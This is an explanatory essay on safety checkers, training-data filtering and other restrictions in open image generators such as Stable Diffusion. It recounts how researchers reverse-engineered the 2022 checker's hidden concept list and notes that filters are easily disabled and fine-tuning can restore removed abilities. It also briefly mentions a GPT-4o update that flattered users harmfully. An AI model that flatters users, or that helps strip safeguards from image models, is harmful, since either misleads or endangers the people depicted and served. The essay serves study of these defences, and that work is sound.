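# Safety checkers and trained-in restrictions in open image generation models

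## How an open image model works and where a restriction can sit

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, was among the first capable models that anyone could download. Boykis points out in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that earlier models such as DALL-E and Midjourney were available only through websites. These models can also produce sexual images of children or of real people who never agreed to it, and developers have looked for ways to prevent this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request, but once it publishes the model, other people can run it on their own computers, where the company can't refuse anything. This has led to a long-running dispute about where in the system a restriction belongs, and whether a restriction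 anywhere in it can remain effective once the model is public.

### One prompt, from text to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "a red bicycle against a brick wall". *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder.

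The text encoder splits the prompt into words and pieces of words (tokens) and turns them into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar contents get similar lists. Stable Diffusion took its text encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model by OpenAI. According to *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023), the encoder outputs a sequence of embeddings, one for each token. The rest of the system works only with these embeddings.

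The denoising network carries out most of the image generation. It starts from a grid of random numbers that is much smaller than the final picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) found in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that a diffusion model needs far less computation when it works on a compressed version of an image instead of its pixels, with little loss of quality. In Stable Diffusion the compressed version is 48 times smaller, according to Stable Diffusion Art's *How does Stable Diffusion work?* At each step the network estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of that noise before the network estimates again. After dozens of steps the grid encodes a bicycle and a wall.

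The network learns this skill in training. The developer takes a real image, compresses it, adds known noise *n*, and scores the network on the squared difference between *n* and the network's guess. Repeating this over a very large collection of captioned images teaches the network what pictures look like and which words go with them. The words enter through cross-attention. For every patch of the grid, the network calculates how relevant each token is and mixes in information from the tokens in that proportion. A patch near the bottom may draw mostly on "bicycle", and one near the edge on "brick".

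There is one more piece of arithmetic in the loop, and it matters later. At every step the network makes two guesses, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them, as Kim and Qi set out:

final guess = empty guess + α × (prompted guess − empty guess)

If the guess for one cell of the grid is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.3 with the user's prompt, and α is 5, the final guess is 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. The program multiplies the difference the prompt makes, so the picture follows the prompt more closely. Subtracting the multiplied difference instead of adding it pushes the picture away from the concept in the prompt.

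Last, the image decoder expands the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

Newer models keep this layout but use larger components. Flux 2, a model family Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, uses a 24-billion-parameter language model to interpret the prompt and a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) to denoise the image, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*. A restriction designed around one model's text encoder may therefore not fit the next model, even though that model still has a text encoder where a restriction can act.

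### CLIP and cosine similarity

A program can also use CLIP to judge what a picture shows. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space, so a photograph and a sentence can be compared directly. Each training batch contained 32,768 image-text pairs. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own text, and lowered it for the more than one billion mismatched pairings in the batch.

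Similarity is measured as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the lengths of both lists. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has the embedding (2, 1, 2), the text "a red bicycle" has (2, 2, 1), and the text "a bowl of soup" has (1, 2, −2). Each embedding has length 3.

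- Photograph and "a red bicycle": (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.
- Photograph and "a bowl of soup": (2 + 2 − 4) / (3 × 3) = 0.

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common by this measure. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the value, because it depends only on direction.

A developer can use this tool to test an image for any concept that has an embedding, without first collecting labelled examples of that concept. The program that checked finished images in the 2022 release compared images with concepts in this way. The comparison gives a degree of resemblance, so someone still has to decide how much resemblance is too much.

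### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, run and change them. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, reports that users can run such a model on their own hardware and adapt it in ways the developer did not plan for, and that the developer can neither see what they do nor withdraw access.

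The hardware needs are modest. Qwen Image 2.1, which Alibaba released in September 2026, runs on graphics cards that gamers bought several years ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. The text encoder, decoder and safety program arrive together but are separate pieces of software, and because the user runs them all, the user can remove or replace any of them.

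People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes a popular form that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small number of added parameters, and calls it fast and cheap. Most fine-tuning is ordinary creative or commercial work, such as teaching a model a house style or a product's appearance. Developers advertise fine-tuning, and The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* lists fine-tuning on one's own data among that model's features. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something its developer tried to keep out.

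The developer also cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users to a harmful degree, it restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but the downloaded copies would remain.

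Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. The European Open Source AI Index found weights for the downloadable version of Flux 2, but no training code or list of data sources. Outsiders can run that model, but they have to rely on the developer's account of what it left out of the training set.

### Seven places for a restriction

Someone can try to restrict a model at these points, listed in order from its creation to its use.

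1. Training data. The developer removes images before training, which is data filtering. Black Forest Labs (2026), for instance, filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material as well as known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The developer alone controls this step, and only once. After release nobody can change what the published model learned from, but any user can supply more images through fine-tuning.

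2. Trained weights. The developer changes the finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which is concept erasure. The restriction travels inside the downloaded file and there is no separate program to switch off. Control over the file, however, now lies with the user, who can go on training it.

3. Guidance during generation. The weights stay as they are, and the program that runs the denoising loop steers each step away from unwanted content. The user runs that loop and decides whether the steering is part of it.

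4. A check on the prompt. Software examines the text before generation starts and then refuses it or rewrites it. Kim and Qi describe systems that use a language model for this. After an open release such a check operates only if the user keeps it.

5. A check on the finished image. A safety checker is a separate program that examines the picture and withholds it if it judges the picture unsafe. This too is the user's to keep or discard. Casper and colleagues consider filters of this sort well worth publishing alongside a model, yet leave them off their own list of safeguards for open-weight models, on the ground that a user can disable them trivially.

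6. The hosting service. Some hosts run a model for customers, and on their own machines they keep full control and can apply any of the checks above. Others store the files for download. The page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* on Hugging Face, the largest such site, makes visitors share contact details and accept a licence and an acceptable use policy before it releases the files. Either kind of host can turn a person away. Neither has any hold over a copy that has already left, and users can pass copies on by other routes.

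7. Licence and law. A licence binds whoever accepts it, and the developer has to find and pursue those who break it, which NTIA considers hard. Legislatures, regulators and courts control the law, and their reach extends well past the person at the keyboard. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, map eleven kinds of technology behind sexual images made without consent, among them search engines, app stores and payment processors. Each has an operator whom a law can address.

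Restrictions at places 3 to 5 work only if the person they are meant to restrain cooperates. They are still useful, since most users do not want to produce abusive images and many never change a default. But this weakness is why developers of open models became interested in the training data and the weights, where a restriction at least remains in place after the model is downloaded. Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* combines filtering before training, further training to suppress unsafe output, and rules of use for its hosted service.

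### Four kinds of harm

Arguments about placement often go wrong because the two sides have different images in mind.

CSAM is illegal to make or possess in most countries, whatever the purpose, so there is no legitimate use to protect. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) cite more than 440,000 reports relating to AI-generated material that the US clearing house for missing and exploited children received in the first half of 2025. The figure counts reports, not images, and an increase can partly reflect more diligent reporting. This harm is hard to address within the model itself for two reasons. First, a model that never saw an abusive image may still produce one by combining what it learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism with harmless concepts. They trained models on pictures of blond people and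 pictures of people in glasses, with no overlap, and the models generated blond people in glasses. Second, US law forbids researchers to generate such material even as a test, so developers test substitute concepts or skip the test.

Sexual images of real people made without their consent pose a different problem, because a checker can detect nudity but cannot determine from the pixels whether the person agreed. Removing someone's photographs from the training data also helps little when a user can supply a new one. Ding and colleagues report that users can now make a fake nude from a single photograph within minutes. They also report that in December 2025, users of X made thousands of sexualized images of women and girls with Grok, a model that its owner ran on its own servers. A host's control over a model therefore prevents such images only if the host uses it. Legal rules, by contrast,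 can depend directly on whether the person consented.

Most violent images are lawful, and much of the demand for them comes from film, games, history and news. The dispute is over which of them to restrict, and the case is stronger for a restriction that each user or host can adjust than for one fixed in the weights for everybody. The 2022 checker did not address violence. Boykis describes its reference list as 17 sexual terms, although the model card (the notice of intended uses published with the model) also counted gore and breaches of copyright as misuse.

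A picture in the style of a living illustrator contains nothing that a safety checker could flag, and copyright generally protects particular works, not styles. The artist may still lose commissions to such pictures. Filtering can remove the artist's work from a future model's training data. For a model that already exists, concept erasure seems the more natural remedy, since the target is narrow and has a name. Kim and Qi use Van Gogh as their example.

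### What it would mean for a restriction to hold

Casper and colleagues write that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and calls for tools to trace harmful models because prevention alone is not enough. Restrictions in different places are therefore best compared by how much effort, data and skill it takes to defeat them, and by how many of the people who would misuse the model will go to that trouble. Laboratory work can measure the effort, but the number of people is much harder to establish, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the real-world efficacy of technical safeguards for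 open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

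## The case for a separate safety checker

### The release of August 2022

Stability AI gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 and released the model to everyone twelve days later. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which began the release to researchers, reports that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day.

The version of Stable Diffusion given to researchers had no filter, and some people saw that as its main attraction. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion A Model To Rival DALL·E 2 With Fewer Restrictions* contrasted it with OpenAI's hosted model, whose users complained about keyword filters on their prompts and changes that stopped the model from producing likenesses of real people. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that just over a thousand researchers had the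 code and that the plan to release such a system unfiltered was controversial.

The code and weights came out on 22 August under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) recorded that day. Stability AI opened a hosted service, DreamStudio, at the same time, according to PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022). The public version included a safety checker, which *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) traced to a code change the developers made three days before the release. The researchers who had access from 10 August therefore had almost no time to test it.

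Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the checker as "included by default in the overall software package" and adds that its parameters "can be readily adjusted". The stated purpose is to remove images that the user may not want. On that description, the checker serves the user, who is free to decline it. Much of the later criticism instead judged it by whether it stopped users from making images they did want.

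### The argument from modularity

People who favour a separate checker want the model and the restriction kept independent, so that anyone can change one without changing the other. They regard the model as a general tool. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a statement to the US Congress in 2023, Stability AI compared image models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and wrote that the user ultimately determines the output. Users made a similar comparison in protest when the company removed nude images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quoted a chat-group moderator as saying, "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". An anatomy teacher and a horror film director have legitimate uses for pictures that a children's app must never show.

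The deployer, whoever builds the model into a product, knows who will use the product and what the local law requires, while the developer of an open model knows neither. A separate checker lets the deployer choose a strict setting for a school and a loose one for a film studio with the same weights, whereas a restriction trained into the weights applies the developer's choice to everyone.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, measured how much such choices can differ. They wrote five content policies, the loosest permitting all speech and the strictest forbidding a picture of a kiss, and had people label the same 62 pairs of images under each. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0 percent under the loosest policy to 59 percent under the strictest. The researchers intended the extreme policies to be odd, so real deployers probably disagree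 less, but no single fixed rule could satisfy even the moderate policies.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in a separate checker. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 processors. If a developer filters the training data badly, fixing the mistake can require another run of that kind, whereas fixing a bad threshold in a checker means changing one number in a text file. The checker also works with other generators, because it needs only the finished picture. In a forum thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, one participant reported that it worked with a fine-tuned model and noted that it hadn't been trained for a particular version of Stable Diffusion. And because the code is public, outsiders can find its faults. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* makes this point about open models in general, which let researchers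 and authorities "look under the hood".

The last argument is that the person who chooses the subject of an image should answer for it, as a photographer does. The licence makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and anyone who offers the model as a service has to pass the same terms on to their customers.

The argument is strongest for harms that depend on context. A nude or a bloody battlefield may be acceptable in a museum but not in a primary school, and the deployer can judge this better than a developer who published the weights two years earlier. The argument is much weaker for CSAM, because no deployer has a legitimate reason to choose a looser setting. The point about responsibility is also weaker than the rest. A licence can establish who is to blame for a fake nude, but the woman depicted never agreed to its terms, and it is enforced only after the image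 has been made.

### The decision rule

The 2022 checker applies the cosine comparison from the previous section. When the generator has finished a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. The checker's files also contain embeddings of 17 unwanted concepts, which the developers made in advance by running words and short phrases through CLIP's text encoder. Each concept has its own threshold. The program calculates the similarity between the picture and each concept, and if any one similarity is above its threshold, the user gets a black image and a message suggesting another try. The program doesn't add the similarities together, so a picture that falls just below all 17 thresholds still passes.

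The files also contain three "special care" concepts, all describing children. A match with one of these lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, so the program withholds a picture with a child in it at a slightly lower resemblance to a sexual concept. The match alone doesn't block a picture, so an ordinary photograph of a child at the beach should pass.

Write *sᵢ* for the similarity between the picture and concept *i*, and *tᵢ* for that concept's threshold. The rule is then:

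withhold the picture if *sᵢ* > *tᵢ* − *a* for at least one of the 17 concepts

where *a* = 0.01 if the picture exceeds the threshold of any special care concept, and *a* = 0 if it doesn't.

Take a picture whose similarity to one concept is 0.195, with a threshold of 0.20, and suppose that it is far below the threshold for the other sixteen. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

- No special care concept matches. Then *a* = 0, the threshold stays at 0.20, and the picture passes because 0.195 is smaller.
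- The picture also has a similarity of 0.21 to a special care concept whose threshold is 0.20. Then *a* = 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.19, and the program withholds the picture because 0.195 is larger.

The code that Boykis reproduces reaches the same result by adding 0.01 to the scores instead of subtracting it from the thresholds. (An appendix to the paper by Rando and colleagues prints the two cases the wrong way round, though its main text has them right.)

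The real thresholds for the 17 concepts lie between 0.18 and 0.22. They are much lower than the 0.89 in the bicycle example because that example used numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and in practice CLIP gives fairly low similarities even to a picture and a text that match. The narrowness of the range matters more than its low values, because a small error in a similarity can decide the outcome. The special care adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of the distance between the thresholds of the most and least sensitive concepts.

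The adjustment is also the control a deployer would try first. According to a comment in the code, a higher value makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. The adjustment is imprecise because it moves all 17 thresholds together. To allow classical nudes but block pornography, a deployer would have had to change individual thresholds, which is easier when they know which concept each threshold belongs to.

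### What the hidden list contained

The developers had not said what the 17 concepts were, and published them only as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Rando and colleagues compared this to a website storing passwords in scrambled form. They ran long lists of English words through the same text encoder and looked for embeddings identical to the published ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and had close guesses for the other two.

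All 17 entries on the checker's list were sexual, and none covered real people. When the researchers generated violent pictures, including some of children, the checker did not block them. A deployer who had read only that the software included a safety classifier might reasonably have assumed that it blocked more than sexual content.

After the paper came out, the researchers learned that the words were also listed in plain text in a repository belonging to LAION, the non-profit that compiled the training images. No page linked to it, and the Stable Diffusion developers hadn't mentioned it when a user asked about the hidden concepts. The list corrected both guesses and showed that the researchers had misread what the filter covered even after taking it apart. One concept they had taken for nudity in general concerned naked children.

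They also found that the checker withheld harmless pictures. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The researchers think this happens because CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw". Fifteen attempts at one prompt are too few to estimate how often the checker is wrong overall, but they suggest that its errors are unevenly spread, since they can follow associations CLIP learned from text and images on the web. Other reports offer even less evidence. Boykis got a black image when she tried to make a picture of dolphins, and CVPR Daily, the newspaper of a computer vision conference, mentioned in 2023 that the prompt "Asian woman" could produce one. If the second case is typical, false positives would fall hardest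 on groups that the web already sexualises, but none of these reports measured how often they occur.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how well safety checkers identify unsafe images. They searched a database of web pictures and a gallery of AI-generated ones for terms connected with eleven kinds of unsafe content, then labelled about 10,000 of the resulting images by hand. They scored the checkers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that are flagged).

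F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, for example, F1 is 0.96 / 1.4, or about 0.69. On sexual images, the 2022 checker scored 0.785, the highest of the four small classifiers that covered such images. The lowest scored 0.624. GPT-4V, a large commercial model that can answer questions about pictures, scored 0.847, but classifying a thousand images took it about 50 minutes and cost about 20 dollars, a price few free services could afford.

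So the checker was quite good at the one thing it attempted, at least by the standards of its class. If its precision and recall were about equal, roughly one flag in five was wrong and it missed about one unsafe image in five. The test's search terms brought in many borderline pictures, so the error rate on everyday prompts is probably lower. The human labellers also agreed only moderately, which limits how well any classifier could score. The checker scored 0.833 on real images but 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was there to check. To explain this gap in classifiers that show it, Qu and colleagues point to artistic styles and layouts that are less common in photographs.

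The developers told Rando and colleagues that they kept the list secret to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers called this a valid point but judged that the drawbacks outweighed it. A deployer who can't see that violence is missing from the list won't think of adding a second filter for it, and a secret list could also conceal censorship. The researchers took their standard from computer security, where a system should stay safe even if everyone knows how it works.

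The model's documentation gave another reason. According to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the developers hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering less likely. natolambert, a contributor to the model's page, had proposed this wording, and another user responded by asking for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity. The first reason is more respectable, though a warning above the list would have addressed it. Hiding the concepts proved a poor defense against reverse-engineering, because running the word lists took Rando and colleagues about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent.

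This weakens one part of the modular argument as it stood in 2022. The code was open, but people who wanted to improve the checker lacked most of what they needed. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the page where a developer would describe training data, tests and results, has "More information needed" under each of these headings. Better documentation would have fixed that without moving the restriction elsewhere. Rando and colleagues asked for this kind of documentation, a public and regularly updated account of known failures with a named contact for people who find new ones.

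### Who a removable default serves

A small change to the code switched the checker off, and *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) still lists easy removal among the weaknesses of output filters on open models. Rando and colleagues had already concluded that carefully selecting the training images was likely to prevent far more unsafe use than any filter on the output.

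Defenders of the checker can reply that this objection judges it by the wrong user. A company that puts an image generator on its public website has customers to keep and laws to obey, so it wants the restriction and won't remove it. Its usual problem is that someone types an ordinary request and the model accidentally returns an explicit picture. *Making Stable Diffusion Safer for Third Parties*, a thread written for such website owners, found that the default filter usually caught these cases. Its complaint is that a visitor who asked for something innocent is hardly better served by a black square.

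Deployers have continued to choose the checker voluntarily. In May 2024, *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker* (rickstaa, 2024) added it to the software behind Livepeer's image service. The first version made the check optional, and a revision turned it on by default. Stability AI checks both the prompt and the finished image on its own hosted service, and tells customers that the filters sometimes produce false positives.

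These cases are few and come from people who had reason to publicise their caution, but they show that some people willingly use a removable checker. They don't bear on someone who downloads a model to make a fake nude of a classmate. That person runs the model without a deployer, and the checker's default setting is at most a nuisance. (The software's design is not evidence of whether a default changes what people do when they have no firm intention either way.) The reply therefore supports shipping a checker with every open model, but not shipping a checker as the only safeguard, which is close to what happened in August 2022.

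It also depends on quality. A default that covers only nudity, and blocks dolphins, is of limited use even to the most willing deployer.

### Newer image classifiers

The main change since 2022 is that a deployer can now state the rule in words. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), by a team at Google, presents an openly available classifier with 4 billion parameters that takes an image and a written policy and outputs whether the image violates the policy. Google supplies policies on sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons, but deployers can also write their own. Google's policies are public and cover violence, which resolves two of the 2022 complaints.

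Deployers can also choose how cautious to be. The classifier is a language model that also takes images, and it assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "Yes" and "No". Leaving aside two tuning constants, the score is:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A children's site that withholds everything above 0.3 would block the picture, while a film studio with a limit of 0.9 would allow it. The 2022 checker also had adjustable thresholds, but they limited how closely a picture could resemble unnamed concepts, and a deployer had little idea what adding 0.01 would do.

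For training, Google generated about 10,000 images for each policy and added 120,000 pictures from the web. A larger model labelled them, which made it easy to start on a new policy but meant that the classifier learned to match another model's judgement. The team then added borderline cases, built from prompts on which an earlier version of ShieldGemma had disagreed with a larger model. On Google's own test, with about 500 generated images per policy, the classifier reached 80.3 percent precision and 90.4 percent recall for violence, so about one flag in five was wrong and about one violent image in ten got through. For sexual content, precision was 87.6 percent and recall was 89.7 percent.

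But when Piao and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2 on a different test, the images of *UnsafeBench*, it scored lower on sexual content than the checker from 2022. They also tested their own classifier, SafeGuard-VL. The table gives F1 scores on sexual images, out of 100, from their paper and from Qu and colleagues.

| Classifier | What a deployer can set | F1, sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 checker | Thresholds for 17 hidden concepts | 78.5 |
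| GPT-4V | Written instructions | 84.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Written policy and one threshold | 72.9 |
| SafeGuard-VL | Written policy | 89.0 |

Piao and colleagues copied the older checker's score from the original benchmark instead of running it again, so a gap of a few points means little. Different definitions probably explain some of the remaining gap. Google's policy covers explicit sexual acts and pornography, while the benchmark uses a broader notion of sexual content, and when Google relabelled the images by its own policy, many changed from unsafe to safe. Even so, it would be hard to claim from these scores that three years of work made open classifiers uniformly better at recognising nudity. They have improved more in coverage and control. Google says ShieldGemma 2 can't deal with a harmless picture that becomes harmful through the words printed on it, and that its developers tuned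 it only for their three policies.

That last gap matters for the modular argument because a separate checker was supposed to let each deployer fit the restriction to the use. Piao and colleagues built a test of this. They took unsafe images and used an editing program to change only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. The two images in each pair are otherwise almost identical, so a classifier can't rely on the general look of the scene. They then had models judge the pairs under each of the five policies described earlier.

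Both classifiers scored poorly, with ShieldGemma 2 averaging 27.5 out of 100 and the best version of SafeGuard-VL averaging 49.4, barely above the 48.7 of the general-purpose model it was built on. Under a policy that allowed sexual content but forbade other things, ShieldGemma 2 scored 5.6 and SafeGuard-VL 23.1. With only 62 pairs, a few pictures can change these scores substantially. Still, it is fairly clear that the classifiers tend to apply the definition of "unsafe" from their training even when the written policy they are given contradicts it.

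SafeGuard-VL's training was meant to weaken that habit. The researchers first taught a model to describe what was in about 100,000 unsafe images, without asking for a verdict. They then showed it images together with policies and rewarded it when its verdict matched the label for that policy. In one of their examples, a picture of a gun in a museum case is judged under a policy that permits educational displays. An older classifier flagged the picture, and SafeGuard-VL passed it. A deployer with an unusual audience would need this behaviour, but so far the individual examples are more convincing evidence of it than the average scores.

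Like the 2022 design, every classifier in the table runs only when the picture is complete, after the generator has done all the computation, a limit that *InGuard* (2026) points out in its survey of such tools. Some researchers have begun to move the check into the denoising loop. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues found that a small detector can recognise unsafe content after only a few steps, using the network's internal signals behind the difference between the prompted guess and the empty guess. The program can then stop, which in their tests cut generation time by more than 60 percent for the intercepted images. The detector doesn't change the generator's weights and, unlike guidance during generation, doesn't steer the picture.

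*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman et al., 2026) addresses the complaint about black squares. When an image is heading towards a violation, a second model repaints it. The add-on keeps the repair only if the new image complies better with the policy, still matches the prompt and looks as good as before. A website visitor with an innocent request would get a usable picture. The add-on again leaves the base model unchanged.

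Both methods give up some of the independence that made the original checker attractive. The 2022 program needed only a finished picture, so people could attach it to models its developers had never seen. A detector that reads one generator's internal signals presumably has to be refitted for each new generator, and repairing an image during generation requires access to the denoising loop.

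## The case for filtering the training data

### What the model never learned

If a filter on the training data works, the published model has little or no ability to draw the unwanted images, and users have no separate program to switch off. Anyone who wants the ability has to add it through further training, which takes suitable images and a graphics card. Rando and colleagues expected more from this approach than from any check on the output. Filtering also helps the website visitor who got a black square after an innocent request, because a model that never learned nudity is less likely to produce it by accident.

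Developers of open models have more reason to filter their training data than companies that run their models themselves. A reader commenting under The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* explained that Midjourney can train on pornography because it can refuse prompts for it, while Stability AI has to filter the data. The reader thought this made Stability AI's pictures worse.

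Much of the case for filtering rests on the risk to children. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model can't include both children and sexual content, so the developer has to remove one or the other, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He added that no critic had given him a comprehensible reason for publishing a model with both.

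His reasoning rests on how these models combine what they have learned, as in the experiment by Kale and colleagues with blond hair and glasses. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by a child-protection nonprofit, treats such combination as one of two known routes to new abuse images. The other is learning from actual CSAM in the training data. Hardly anyone objects to removing CSAM, but to block the combination a developer has to remove lawful pictures, and the disputes have been about those.

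Mostaque's rule leaves open which lawful pictures to remove. Removing children would spoil a model for family scenes, school books and a good deal of history, and the model could still make fake nudes of adults. Removing adult sexual content takes less away from most users and reduces both risks. Researchers can also check it more easily, because they can lawfully ask a model for a naked adult and look at the result.

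Mostaque also argued that it is much easier to add content to a trained model than to remove it, so he wanted the company to publish a clean base model that other people would adapt through fine-tuning. The anatomy teacher and the horror director could then add back what they need. This is a fair answer to them, but it weakens the overall case for filtering, because someone who wants to make abusive images can do the same.

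OpenAI filtered its training data before Stability AI did. In December 2021, it kept its best GLIDE model private and published a smaller one, trained on data without pictures of people and with some violent images and hate symbols removed. Removing people keeps a model from making fake nudes of real people, but also makes it useless to most illustrators. For DALL-E 2, in April 2022, OpenAI removed explicit sexual and violent images but kept ordinary pictures of people. It found that the filter had also reduced the share of pictures showing women, so it reweighted the remaining images during training to compensate. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, where it also checked prompts.

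### From score to training set

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on part of LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. A developer downloads the images from these links and runs a classifier that scores each one from 0 to 1, with higher scores for images that are more likely to be unsafe. Stability AI used LAION's classifier, which is based on CLIP, like the 2022 checker. The developer chooses a threshold, drops every image that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest.

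Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold for version 2.0 as 0.1 and calls it conservative. A second classifier scored the images for visual appeal, and only those with at least 4.5 stayed in. Write *p* for the safety score and *q* for the score for appeal. Leaving aside images exactly on the safety threshold, the rule is:

keep the image if *p* < 0.1 and *q* ≥ 4.5

For version 2.1, released in December 2022, Stability AI trained the model further with a safety threshold of 0.98. The higher threshold made the filter looser, because the developers now dropped only images that scored above 0.98. The table applies both thresholds to four invented images, all attractive enough to pass the second test.

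| Invented image | Score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mountain lake | 0.02 | Kept | Kept |
| A family on a beach | 0.15 | Dropped | Kept |
| A painted nude | 0.60 | Dropped | Kept |
| A pornographic photograph | 0.99 | Dropped | Dropped |

Both thresholds keep the lake picture and remove the pornography. The 0.1 threshold also removes the family on the beach and the painted nude, which the 0.98 threshold keeps. The beach picture's score of 0.15 is only the classifier's output and can't usefully be read as a 15 percent chance that the picture is pornographic. Developers have to look at samples to learn what a threshold removes.

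A strict threshold can do more damage than the total number of dropped images suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a collection has 1,000 images, of which 300 show people. Because the classifier tends to flag skin, the filter drops 120 of the 300 pictures with people and only 14 of the other 700. The collection loses only 134 images, or about 13 percent, but the model will see 40 percent fewer pictures of people, and their share of the collection falls from 30 percent to about 21.

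A filtering mistake is harder to notice than a mistake by a safety checker. When a checker wrongly blocks a picture, the user sees a black square and can complain. Wrongly dropping a picture from the training data makes the model slightly worse at something for every user, and few of them can trace the weakness to its cause.

Stability AI made version 2.1 by continuing to train version 2.0 with a looser filter. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the smaller model had 1.4 million training steps at the strict threshold, then 220,000 more at the loose one, or roughly one in seven of the new total. The larger model got 155,000 steps at the loose threshold, about one in twelve of its total. Correcting a bad filter can therefore take much less training than the original run, at least when the developers are putting images back. If Mostaque was right about removing content,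 correcting a filter that was too loose would be harder.

The documentation of the change was careless. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the larger model, gives both thresholds in its opening paragraph but only 0.1 under the heading "Training Data", and the card for the smaller model has the same flaw. Someone who checked only that section would have thought version 2.1 was more heavily filtered than it was.

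### The protests against version 2.0

Some users objected to the filter on principle. In *A Top A.I. Art Generator’s Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work by Other*, Whiddington quotes one who complained about "censorship" in the project's main chat channel and asked, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Others returned to the modular argument, saying that Stability AI was taking decisions away from the people who used the model.

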